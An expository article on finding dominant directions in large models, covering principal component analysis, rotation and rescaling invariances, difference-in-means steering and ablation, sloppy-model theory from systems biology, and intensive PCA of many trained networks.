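# Finding the few directions that dominate a large model's behaviour: principal component analysis and other changes of coordinates

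## High-dimensional models and principal component analysis

A large language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which then stay fixed while the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nobody can make sense of billions of numbers one by one, so researchers look for directions, which are combinations of many numbers that change together in fixed proportions. These directions may account for most of the difference between inputs or between models. The standard tool for finding them is principal component analysis (PCA). Given a cloud of points in many dimensions, PCA finds a new set of perpendicular axes, ordered by how widely the points spread along each.

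The method is much older than its use on language models. Pearson (1901) worked out the geometry in *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points*, and Harold Hotelling, who arrived at the method independently, named it in *Analysis of a complex of statistical variables into principal components* (1933). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991 to follow the internal state of a small neural network as it processed a sentence word by word.

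### Parameters, activations and predictions

"A direction in the model" is ambiguous until one says what the points are. There are three common choices.

Each weight is a coordinate in parameter space, so a model is a single point and a training run is a path. A direction in this space specifies how to change many weights at once.

Activation space holds the numbers a network computes internally for one input. Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so the vector at a given depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A point in activation space therefore corresponds to one token in one text at one layer, and typically has a few thousand coordinates.

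The coordinates of prediction space are a model's output probabilities on a fixed set of test inputs. Each model is again a single point, but its position depends only on its outputs, so two models with quite different weights can be at the same point.

The weights and an input together determine the activations, and the activations determine the predictions, but changes of the same size in one space can produce changes of different sizes in the next. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) disturbed the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by a fixed amount and varied only the direction. The predictions changed much more for some directions than for others. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and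 grows as they become more different. For a small disturbance $\delta$, it is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is a Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the activations.

### Changes of coordinates that leave the model alone

The coordinates in which a model happens to arrive are partly an accident. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for the residual stream. Take any rotation $Q$ of the space (strictly, any orthogonal matrix, which may also include a reflection). Apply $Q$ to every weight matrix that writes into the residual stream, and the reverse rotation $Q^\top$ to every matrix that reads from it. Every vector in the stream now points somewhere else, and the model's output is exactly what it was. The only step that might have spoiled this is the normalisation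 between layers, which divides each vector by its length. Rotation does not alter length, so the two operations can change places:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xQ)\,Q^\top=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

Some transformers use a different normalisation that also subtracts a mean, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to fold the extra steps into the neighbouring matrices first.

A statement like "the 700th number in the residual stream tracks whether the text is French" can therefore be true of a model and false of a rotated copy that behaves identically. A feature that lay along one axis before the rotation may be spread across thousands afterwards. Barez and colleagues say such a space has a non-privileged basis. In the inner neurons of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, however, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the axes are meaningful and an arbitrary rotation would break the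 computation.

Separately trained networks can also differ by something close to a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares five small transformers trained from different random seeds. A tool that had learned to reconstruct one network's activations failed badly on the others. Fitting a single rotation per site to align the two sets of activations brought its accuracy, measured as a share of variance, back to within 0.025 of that achieved in each network's own coordinates. The networks were tiny, with 64 coordinates in the residual stream, so the result shows that this can happen but does not establish that it holds for large models.

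Rescaling, the other kind of harmless change, preserves the model's function but can change how sensitive the output is to each weight. For example, the model $f(x)=abx$ has two weights, and the settings $a=1,\ b=1$ and $a=10,\ b=0.1$ compute the same function. At the first setting, the output is equally sensitive to both weights. At the second, a small change in $b$ affects the output a hundred times as much as an equal change in $a$. A ranking of the weights by sensitivity therefore depends on which of the equivalent settings is used. The same is true of networks built on the common ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying the weights into a neuron by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the output unchanged.

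### Principal component analysis step by step

Principal component analysis starts from a table $X$ with $n$ rows, one per observation, and a column for each variable. In activation space a row is the vector for one token, so $M$ texts of $L$ tokens each give $ML$ rows, as in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). In parameter space a row might be a copy of all the weights saved at some moment in training. The algebra is the same in both cases, and this account follows *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016).

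1. Centre the data. Subtract the average row $\mu$ from every row, which puts the middle of the cloud at the origin. Call the result $\tilde X$.
2. Form the covariance matrix, $S=\tilde X^\top\tilde X/(n-1)$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each variable, and each off-diagonal entry is positive where two variables tend to rise together and negative where one rises as the other falls.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $S$. The variance of the data along a unit vector $a$ is $a^\top Sa$. Maximising this while holding the length of $a$ at 1 gives the equation $Sa=\lambda a$. A vector that $S$ stretches without turning is an eigenvector, and the stretch factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The variance along $a$ is then simply $\lambda$.
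4. Rank the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The one with the largest is the first principal component, PC1; PC2 has the largest variance available perpendicular to PC1, and so on down. Positions along different components are uncorrelated.
5. Keep the first $k$ and describe each observation by its $k$ positions along them.

(Statisticians usually reserve "principal component" for the list of positions and not for the direction itself. Work on neural networks mostly uses it for the direction.)

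The usual measure of success is explained variance, the share of the total that the retained components hold:

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_p},$$

where $p$ is the number of variables. Jolliffe and Cadima's own example is a set of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. PC1 holds 78.8% of the variance and is a weighted average of all nine measurements, in effect the size of the tooth. PC2 holds another 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, an aspect of shape. Nine numbers become two, and both have a plain meaning. That is the result people hope for when they turn the method on a language model.

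A case small enough to do by hand has two variables with covariance matrix

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $S$ by $(1,1)$ gives $(9,9)$, and multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,-1)$, so these vectors are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 9 and 1. PC1 is the diagonal along which both variables rise together, and it accounts for 9/10 of the variance.

Whether this cloud counts as one-dimensional depends on the rule. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common cut-off, "if subjective", and by that rule one component is enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* reports the number of components needed for 95%, which here is two. The participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, needs no cut-off. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spectrum. For eigenvalues 9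 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2. When two papers disagree about how many dimensions a model uses, the first thing to check is whether they counted the same way.

Leaving out centring can change the answer completely. If the same cloud has a mean of $(10,0)$ and step 1 is skipped, the matrix to analyse becomes $S+\mu\mu^\top$, whose top-left entry is 105. Its leading eigenvector lies about 2 degrees from the first axis, and the corresponding eigenvalue is 96% of the total. This direction mostly reflects where the cloud is, not how it varies. Uncentred PCA is still useful for some purposes. SliceGPT uses it, as Thrash and colleagues point out, because the method aims to reproduce the activations themselves, including their mean.

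### The singular value decomposition and Pearson's line

In practice, software almost always computes the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred table, $\tilde X=ULA^\top$, without forming $S$. Here $U$ and $A$ have perpendicular unit columns and $L$ is diagonal. The columns of $A$ are the principal components, and their variances are the squared diagonal entries of $L$ divided by $n-1$. Keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $L$ gives the approximation to $\tilde X$ with the smallest squared error possible using $k$ directions.

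Pearson came to principal component analysis by looking for the line that best fits a scatter of points. Ordinary regression gives two different lines for the same points, because it measures the misses vertically when predicting one variable and horizontally when predicting the other. For ten points in Pearson's paper, the two slopes are −0.540 and −0.566. Pearson measured the misses at right angles to the line, which treats the variables alike, and got a slope of −0.546. This line passes through the average point and runs along the long axis of the ellipse that the cloud of points forms. It is also the line along which the points have the greatest variance. By Pythagoras's theorem, each point's squared distance from the average point is the sum of a squared distance along the line and a squared distance perpendicular to it. The total is fixed, so minimising the perpendicular part maximises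 the part along the line.

### Dependence on units

Now multiply the first variable in the worked example by 10, as if someone had switched from centimetres to millimetres. The covariance matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}500&40\\40&5\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 503.2 and 1.8. PC1 has gone from 90% of the variance to 99.6%, and it has swung round until it lies less than 5 degrees from the first axis. The relation between the two variables is the same as before. Someone who saw only the second analysis might report that a single variable explains nearly everything.

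One response is to standardise the variables by dividing each one by its standard deviation before starting. Both versions of the example then give the same matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and the correlation, 0.8, off it. Another is whitening, which rotates the data to the principal components and then divides the position along each component by the square root of that component's eigenvalue, making the cloud round.

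| Treatment of the data | Eigenvalues | PC1's share | Direction of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 9 and 1 | 90% | the diagonal, 45° from the first axis |
| First variable × 10 | 503.2 and 1.8 | 99.6% | 4.6° from the first axis |
| Standardised (either version) | 1.8 and 0.2 | 90% | the diagonal |
| Whitened (either version) | 1 and 1 | 50%, for any direction | none singled out |

Standardising and whitening both have drawbacks. Standardising suits variables with unrelated units, such as weight and temperature, but its result depends on the original axes, which are arbitrary in a residual stream. Suppose we rotate the model's axes to line up with the principal components of the example, without changing its behaviour. The covariance matrix becomes diagonal, with entries 9 and 1. Standardising turns both into 1, so PCA can no longer single out PC1. Plain PCA avoids this problem because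 rotating the data leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and rotates the components with the data. Whitening is also safe under rotation, but it removes the differences in variance that PCA uses to rank directions, and it magnifies small noisy directions to the size of large ones. It makes sense when directions will be chosen by some other means, such as a set of labels.

The percentages in a PCA of a model are therefore percentages of a variance that depends on how the analyst chose the rows and scaled the columns. The experiment by Thrash and colleagues suggests that directions with large variance are not necessarily important for the model's output.

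### Directions from labels: the difference in means

PCA uses no labels. If a researcher already knows which property matters, say whether a model refuses a request, there is a more direct route. Average the activations over the prompts that the model refuses, average them over the prompts it answers, and subtract:

$$v=\mathbb E[h\mid \text{refuses}]-\mathbb E[h\mid \text{answers}].$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. Its length is the distance between the two averages, and it points from answering towards refusing. A principal component has length 1 by convention, and its sign is arbitrary, so $a$ and $-a$ serve equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for this kind of work, therefore has to check after running PCA which end of the component belongs to the positive examples, and flip the component if necessary.

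PC1 and the difference in means can be perpendicular. Suppose we make two copies of the cloud from the worked example, one centred on $(1,-1)$ for refusals and one on $(-1,1)$ for answers. In the combined data, the variance is still 9 along the main diagonal and is now 3 across it, so PC1 is the main diagonal, with 75% of the variance. Both groups have the same mean along PC1, and if the clouds have the same shape, we can't infer a point's group from its position there. The difference in means is $(2,-2)$, which runs across the diagonal, and along that direction the group means are 2.8 within-group standard deviations apart. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found a similar case in a Llama chat model. On a dataset about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular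 to the one PCA picked.

A popular compromise runs PCA on the differences within matched pairs of examples. Im and Li point out that this fails when every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector $v^*$. The mean difference then recovers $v^*$ exactly, but the differences have no variance, so PC1 is undefined. This happens because PCA's centring step subtracts the average difference, which is $v^*$ itself. One of the two variants in EasySteer avoids the problem by subtracting the midpoint of each pair from both members, which leaves plus half the difference for one member and minus half for the other. These already average to zero, so centring removes nothing, and in Im and Li's case PC1 lies along $v^*$.

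Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the single shift that brings negative examples closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. Any mean has this property, so the proof alone does not show that the shift will change behaviour best, but their tests lend support to that claim. For refusal, the mean difference brought the average probability of the target answer to 87.5%, compared with 64.5% for PCA of the differences.

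Researchers can also combine labels with PCA. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) fits 150 principal components to sentences in two languages, then picks the component, not necessarily PC1, along which the languages are furthest apart relative to their spread.

### Steering and ablation

The methods so far only describe data. A direction may separate French text from English perfectly and still have no effect on the model's behaviour, because no later layer uses it. To test whether a direction has an effect, researchers intervene on the model while it runs.

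Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, $h\to h+\alpha v$, and the experimenter looks for a change in the output. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. For a unit vector $v$ the formula is

$$h\to h-(h^\top v)\,v,$$

and for several perpendicular directions at once, collected as the columns of a matrix $U$, it is $h\to(I-UU^\top)h$. With $h=(3,1)$ and $v$ along the diagonal, ablation leaves $(1,-1)$: the part that the two coordinates share is gone and the contrast between them survives. A gentler version sets the position along $v$ to its average over many inputs instead of to zero, so that the model does not meet a value it would never normally see. The damage can then be scored by the KL divergence between the predictions before and after, or by the drop in accuracy on some task.

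If ablating a direction destroys a behaviour, the model was relying on something along that direction. If steering along the direction produces the behaviour where it was absent, then the push is enough to cause it, at least at that strength and on those inputs. Either result is evidence of cause, which explained variance cannot provide, but does not establish how the model produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that one push may disturb several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

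### A few directions or many

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour a few directions can explain. On one view a few are enough, because the eigenvalues fall off steeply, the leading components have recognisable meanings, and much of the remainder can be removed with little harm. SliceGPT supports this view. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the residual stream of the 70-billion-parameter LLAMA-2 to its principal components, deleted the smallest until up to a quarter of the model's parameters were gone, and kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. On the other view behaviour is spread over a great many directions, each of which matters only occasionally and so looks negligible in an average over all inputs. Zhong (2026) includes both ideas in a set of lecture slides, *PCA and factor analysis*, which says that transformers represent concepts as low-dimensional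 subspaces, but that the "long tails in spectra do matter" because they may hold rich and diverse knowledge. The two views are partly compatible. Each concept could have a single direction of its own while the model holds many thousands of concepts, perhaps even more than it has dimensions (the hypothesis of superposition). If there are more concepts than dimensions, PCA cannot list them all, because it returns no more perpendicular axes than there are dimensions. SliceGPT's results are consistent with either view, since a model that has lost a quarter of its parameters still has thousands of directions left.

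## The case from parameter sensitivity

The most general argument that a few directions suffice comes from physics and systems biology, and it is older than large language models. Researchers in those fields build models with dozens of unknown constants, such as the rates of reactions in a cell, and adjust the constants until the model reproduces their measurements. The Cornell physicist James Sethna and his collaborators noticed that the predictions of many such models depended strongly on a few combinations of the constants and hardly at all on other combinations. They called these models sloppy. If most models with many parameters are sloppy, we should expect a neural network to be sloppy too, even before looking inside it.

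### Stiff and sloppy directions

Suppose a model has parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ and makes $M$ numerical predictions $y_1,\dots,y_M$. Collect the derivatives in a matrix $J$ with entries $J_{i\mu}=\partial y_i/\partial\theta_\mu$. A small change $\delta$ in the parameters moves the predictions by $J\delta$, and the squared length of that move is $\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta$. For least-squares fitting, the matrix

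$$g=J^\top J$$

is the Fisher information matrix, provided we measure each prediction in units of its error bar. (It is also the Hessian of half the squared error wherever the model fits perfectly.) Eigenvectors of $g$ with large eigenvalues are the stiff directions, and those with small eigenvalues are the sloppy ones.

A language model outputs probabilities, so it needs a more general definition. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, replace squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small change of parameters, as for a small change of activations, it is approximately quadratic:

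$$D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top g\,\delta,\qquad g_{\mu\nu}=-\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\partial^2\log p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_\mu\,\partial\theta_\nu}.$$

If the errors are Gaussian with unit width, the divergence is exactly half the squared distance between the predictions, and $g$ reduces to $J^\top J$.

The group's favourite example is a sample that contains two radioactive substances, watched by an instrument that registers only the total:

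$$y(t)=e^{-\theta_1t}+e^{-\theta_2t}.$$

Let the decay rates be 1 and 1.2 and the observation times 0.5, 1 and 2. Then

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-0.303&-0.274\\-0.368&-0.301\\-0.271&-0.181\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}0.301&0.243\\0.243&0.199\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two columns of $J$ are nearly proportional, because raising either rate changes the total in much the same way. The eigenvalues are about 0.498 and 0.0014, a ratio near 360. A step along the stiff eigenvector, $(0.78,\,0.63)$, raises both rates, while a step along the sloppy one, $(0.63,\,-0.78)$, raises one and lowers the other. Eigenvalues measure squared changes in the predictions, so a step along the sloppy direction has to be about 19 times as long ($\sqrt{360}$) to change the predictions by the same amount.

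| Time | Rates 1 and 1.2 | Both raised: 1.1 and 1.3 | One raised, one lowered: 1.1 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 1.099 | 1.154 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.185 | 0.222 |

With error bars of 0.01, an experimenter could easily rule out the pair of rates 1.1 and 1.3, but could not distinguish two rates of 1.1 from the true pair.

More substances make the problem far worse. In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, Waterfall, Casey and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a mixture of twelve common radionuclides. Each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the last was $10^{10}$ times smaller than the first. They had assumed the correct model and complete data, so the problem came from the similarity of the decay curves, not from a shortage of measurements.

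### Seventeen models of living cells

Radioactive mixtures might be a special case. To check, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, collected 17 published models, mostly from a public database. Their subjects included circadian rhythms, metabolism and cell signalling, and they had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, Gutenkunst and colleagues computed how much the simulated time course of every molecule's concentration would change as the parameters moved away from their published values. They differentiated with respect to the logarithms of the parameters, so that a 10% change in a fast rate counted the same as a 10% change in a slow one.

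All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters could move more than a thousand times as far along the sloppiest direction as along the stiffest for the same effect on the model's behaviour. The eigenvectors seldom lined up with single parameters, and even the stiff ones tended to mix many, so nobody could have found the important directions by testing one parameter at a time.

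The eigenvalues were also spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there is no natural cutoff between the directions that matter and the rest. Suppose each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before. The first then holds 90% of the total, and someone using the explained-variance rule might call the model one-dimensional, even though the gap after the first eigenvalue is no wider on that scale than the gap after the fifth. The number of directions that matter depends on how small a change in the predictions one cares about. If the error bars become ten times smaller, the threshold on the eigenvalues drops a hundredfold and two more directions matter. This slow growth favours the view that a few directions suffice.

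Waterfall and colleagues explain the even spacing by assuming that the parameters are interchangeable, as the decay rates are, and all lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of one another. The predictions then depend mainly on the average rate, less on how spread out the rates are, and less again on finer details of their distribution. Each further detail brings in another factor of $\epsilon$, so the $m$th eigenvalue shrinks like $\epsilon^{2(m-1)}$, and the eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a log scale. The derivation relies on a conjecture about matrices that they tested numerically but did not prove. The parameters of real biological models are not fully interchangeable, but Waterfall and colleagues suggest that such models contain groups of parameters that nearly are.

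### Good predictions from unknown parameters

A sloppy model can make precise predictions even though the data cannot determine its parameters. One of the 17 models, for example, describes how growth factors activate a chain of proteins in rat cells. Brown and colleagues had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments, and the fit did not determine any parameter to better than a factor of 50. The model still gave a precise prediction of how one protein, ERK, would respond when a drug blocked part of the network.

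Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how precisely one would have to measure the individual parameters to predict equally well. Only 24 of them affect the ERK prediction, but the experimenter would have to measure every one to within 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 would make the prediction too vague to be useful, even if the other 23 were known precisely. Fitting the whole system works better because it constrains the stiff combinations of parameters directly and lets the sloppy ones vary in ways that don't harm the prediction.

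The new prediction must depend on the same stiff combinations as the old data, though. In the radioactive example, the rate pairs (1, 1.2) and (1.1, 1.1) give totals at time 1 that differ by only 0.003, but the amounts they give for the first substance alone differ by 0.035, more than ten times as much.

### The model manifold

Eigenvalues describe the effect of small changes around one setting of the parameters. To see the whole range of a model's behaviour, Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009), in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?*, plotted its predictions for every possible setting as points, which together form the model manifold. For a model with two decay rates and three observation times, the manifold is a curved sheet in three-dimensional space, with edges where a rate reaches zero or infinity and a fold where the two rates are equal. The measured data are a point in the same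 space, usually a little off the sheet, and fitting the model means finding the nearest point on the sheet.

Transtrum and colleagues measured the widths of such a manifold by starting near its centre and following geodesics, the straightest paths a curved surface allows, until they reached an edge. For an eight-dimensional manifold from a sum of exponentials, the widths shrank by a roughly constant factor from each direction to the next, over about four orders of magnitude. They named the shape a hyper-ribbon because an ordinary ribbon is similarly much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. The widths closely followed the square roots of the eigenvalues. In a longer paper, *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (2010), Transtrum, Machta and Sethna found the same agreement in a small neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. The agreement failed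 for the growth-factor model, whose widths had the same spacing as the square roots but were several orders of magnitude smaller. They think the starting point was close to a corner of that manifold, so the geodesics reached an edge early.

Why should the manifold be a ribbon? The argument comes from the theory of interpolation. Let $f(t)$ be the curve that a model predicts over time, and suppose it is smooth in the sense that $|f^{(n)}(t)|/n!$ is at most about $R^{-n}$, where $R$ is the time over which the curve changes appreciably. Fix its values at $n$ times $t_1,\dots,t_n$. Exactly one polynomial $P_{n-1}$ of degree at most $n-1$ passes through those values, and at any other time $t_0$ the curve can differ from it only by

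$$f(t_0)-P_{n-1}(t_0)=(t_0-t_1)\cdots(t_0-t_n)\,\frac{f^{(n)}(\xi)}{n!}$$

for some intermediate time $\xi$. If all the fixed times lie within $0.3R$ of $t_0$, the difference is at most $0.3^n$: 0.3 after one fixed value, 0.09 after two, 0.027 after three. Fixing a value is the same as cutting a slice through the manifold, so each slice is thinner than the last by a roughly constant factor. On this account, a model with many parameters is a machine for drawing smooth curves between data points. Once a few points are in place there is little freedom left, however many parameters remain.

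*Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews a proof that makes this rigorous. If the predictions are smooth enough, the whole manifold must fit inside an ellipsoid whose successive axes shrink geometrically. One such ellipsoid contains the manifolds of three unrelated models: decaying exponentials, the speed of an enzyme reaction and the course of an epidemic. The result does not require some processes to be much faster than others, which is the textbook reason for ignoring details. Gutenkunst and colleagues had already found that the growth-factor model's eigenvalues spanned five orders of magnitude even with every rate and concentration set to 1.

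The proof covers least-squares models whose predictions vary smoothly with a control such as time or temperature. Quinn and colleagues also find ribbons in several models that predict probabilities, but the evidence there is empirical. Extending the proof to a language model would require a further argument, because changing one word of a prompt is not obviously a small step along a smooth axis. According to the 2009 paper, the pattern should also fail in models whose parameters can each be determined separately from the data and in models that respond chaotically to their parameters.

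The ribbon picture, if it is right, also explains why principal component analysis so often works, a connection Transtrum and colleagues make in the 2015 review. Suppose each row of a data table comes from the same sloppy system at a different setting of its parameters. Every row is then a point on one ribbon. Because the ribbon is fairly flat as well as thin, a few perpendicular axes will capture most of the spread among the rows.

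### Simpler models at the edge

Every point on a thin ribbon is close to an edge, and the edge has one dimension fewer than the ribbon. Transtrum and colleagues use this to simplify models, in what they call the manifold boundary approximation method. They find the sloppiest direction and follow a geodesic along it until it reaches an edge. They then identify the limit that the parameters approach there, write down the simpler model that this limit defines, and fit it to the original model's behaviour. They repeat these steps until the model is simple enough.

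In the radioactive example, moving along the sloppy direction brings the two decay rates together. The path soon reaches the fold, where the rates are equal and the model becomes $2e^{-\theta t}$, which has only one parameter. Setting $\theta=1.095$ reproduces all three original predictions to within about 0.002.

Applied to the growth-factor model, the method reduced 48 parameters to 12 and 29 differential equations to 6, and the small model fits the same data and makes the same predictions as the large one. The sloppiest eigenvector at the start was an unreadable mixture of many constants. As the path approached the edge, the mixture turned until only two constants were left in it, a reaction rate $k$ and a saturation constant $K_M$, both heading for infinity with their ratio fixed. In that limit

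$$\frac{k[A][B]}{K_M+[A]}\;\to\;\frac{k}{K_M}[A][B],$$

where $[A]$ and $[B]$ are concentrations, and one parameter replaces two. The smallest eigenvalue goes to zero at such an edge, and *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015) uses this as the sign that the path has arrived. One of the 12 surviving parameters is a product and quotient of seven of the original constants. This is probably the best result on the side of the few: the reduced model still works, and each of its parameters has a definite meaning in terms of the old ones.

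The method needs a manifold with suitable edges. *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (2016) finds such edges in many classes of model, including networks and dynamical systems. However, a simpler model does not always lie at an edge. Quinn and colleagues point out that if a coupling between two magnetic spins can be positive or negative, the natural simplification is to set it to zero, which is in the middle of its range.

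### Do the eigenvalues depend on the choice of parameters?

The eigenvalues of $g$ depend on the choice of parameters, which is a serious objection to the case from parameter sensitivity. Changing the unit of one rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies the corresponding row and column of $g$ by 1,000, although no prediction changes. A suitable change of parameters can turn $g$ at a given point into any positive definite matrix, including one whose eigenvalues are all equal. Waterfall and colleagues give the example of fitting a polynomial, which is extremely sloppy if the parameters are the coefficients of $1, x, x^2, \ldots$, because high powers of $x$ have similar shapes. If the same polynomial is written as a sum of Legendre polynomials, which have quite different shapes, every eigenvalue becomes 1. Neural networks have the same problem, because the weights around a ReLU neuron can be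 rescaled without changing the network's output.

Transtrum and colleagues reply that relabelling the parameters does not change the widths of the manifold, because those widths are distances between predictions. Raising one decay rate from 10 to infinity lowers the predicted total at time 0.5 by 0.007, and a change of units cannot widen that range. This argument works only if the manifold has finite widths. If the polynomials' coefficients can take any value, their manifold has no edges and no finite widths, so its sloppiness did come from the choice of coordinates. The decay model's manifold has finite widths because each exponential is confined between 0 and 1.

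The reply holds for the claim that behaviour has few effective dimensions, but the individual eigenvectors still depend on the choice of parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues defend the usual choice in biology, the rate constants, because experiments and evolution both act on them directly. It is less clear that a similar argument justifies using a network's raw weights, since many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

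### Do the stiff directions depend on the experiments?

They also depend on which predictions go into $J$. Jagadeesan, Raman and Tangirala (2023) show in *Sloppiness* that even the two-exponential model can stop being sloppy when the experimenter changes the starting amounts of the two substances. With large models, the consequences can be more serious than a change in whether the model is called sloppy.

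Apgar and colleagues had searched more than 160,000 possible experiments on the growth-factor network and found five that together should determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) tested this apparent solution to sloppiness by simulation in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*. To stand in for the real network, they built a more detailed model with 70 parameters, in which each enzyme first binds its target and then acts on it. They used it to generate data for the five experiments and fitted the 48-parameter model to those data. A good model should have had a total squared error of about 7,000, but the error was never below 96,000. The fit still constrained the parameters fairly well, to within about 40%, but the effective error bars had grown to cover nearly the whole range of possible outcomes,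 so the model could no longer predict them.

The five experiments made previously irrelevant details matter. In them, about 60 directions of the detailed model had effects larger than the noise, more than a model with 48 parameters could reproduce. White and colleagues found a similar pattern in real measurements of how intestinal cells repair their DNA after radiation. A six-parameter model fit the first 19 experiments adequately, with an estimated model error of 0.76 times the experimental noise. When they extended the set to 35 experiments, the estimated error rose to 2.0 times the noise.

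White and colleagues recommend a hierarchy of models, each suited to a certain range of experiments, rather than abandoning simple models. This seems right when one knows in advance which questions the model will be used to answer. But it weakens any claim that a model has a single set of important directions. The Fisher matrix of a language model measures its sensitivity on the texts used to compute it, and a direction that is sloppy on news articles could be stiff on chess games.

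### Sloppy models with well-determined parameters

The parameters of a sloppy model can still be determined in some cases, although many readers of the early papers took sloppiness to mean that they cannot. In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) examined six sloppy models, including the growth-factor model, and found that perfect data would determine all their parameters, at least locally. Noisy data can also be enough. For a 14-step reaction pathway with 16 parameters, they designed additional experiments by computer and simulated the results. The model remained sloppy, but the average uncertainty of its parameters fell to 4.7% and the largest to 10.5%.

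Sloppiness depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues, whereas the precision of the parameters depends on the eigenvalues' absolute size. In the radioactive example, the uncertainty in each decay rate is larger than the rate itself when the error bars are 0.1, but only about 2% of the rate when they are 0.001. The ratio of the eigenvalues is 360 in both cases, because smaller error bars multiply both eigenvalues by the same factor.

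An uneven spectrum therefore doesn't prove that a few directions are enough. Many of the manifold's widths must also be smaller than the precision the task requires. Quinn and colleagues give the standard cosmological model as a counterexample. When fitted to the cosmic microwave background, it is sloppy by the usual test, but the measurements are precise enough to determine all its parameters.

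## The case from comparing many trained networks

A Fisher matrix describes the neighbourhood of one model. Another way to count the directions that matter is to train many networks, treat each one as a point, and measure how the points spread out. If networks with different designs and histories still differ along only a few axes, then training may use only a few. Researchers have compared networks' predictions, weights and answers to questions in this way, and the predictions provide the best evidence so far.

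### Intensive principal component analysis

The largest comparison of predictions comes from a group that includes Mao, Griniasty, Sethna and Transtrum. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), they trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The networks had between 0.3 million and 44 million weights and differed in architecture, optimiser, learning rate, regularisation and random starting weights. The group saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 models.

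A convolutional network and a transformer can be compared by their predictions, even though their weights cannot be matched one by one. Each saved model assigns ten probabilities to each of 50,000 pictures. The ten must add up to 1, so only nine are free, and every model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues map these points with intensive PCA, which starts from distances between models instead of a covariance matrix.

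1. For each pair of models $u$ and $v$, compute the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the $N$ pictures:

$$d_B(u,v)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)},$$

where $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that model $u$ gives to class $c$ for picture $n$. The inner sum is 1 if the two models agree exactly on a picture, and it falls towards 0 as their predictions cease to overlap.

2. Put the distances between all $m$ models in a matrix $D$ and centre it, $W=-\tfrac12LDL$, where $L$ is the identity matrix with $1/m$ subtracted from every entry.
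3. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $W$, and rank them by the absolute size of the eigenvalue.
4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute size. The result lists every model's position along one axis of the map.

If $D$ held squared straight-line distances, these steps would reproduce ordinary PCA.

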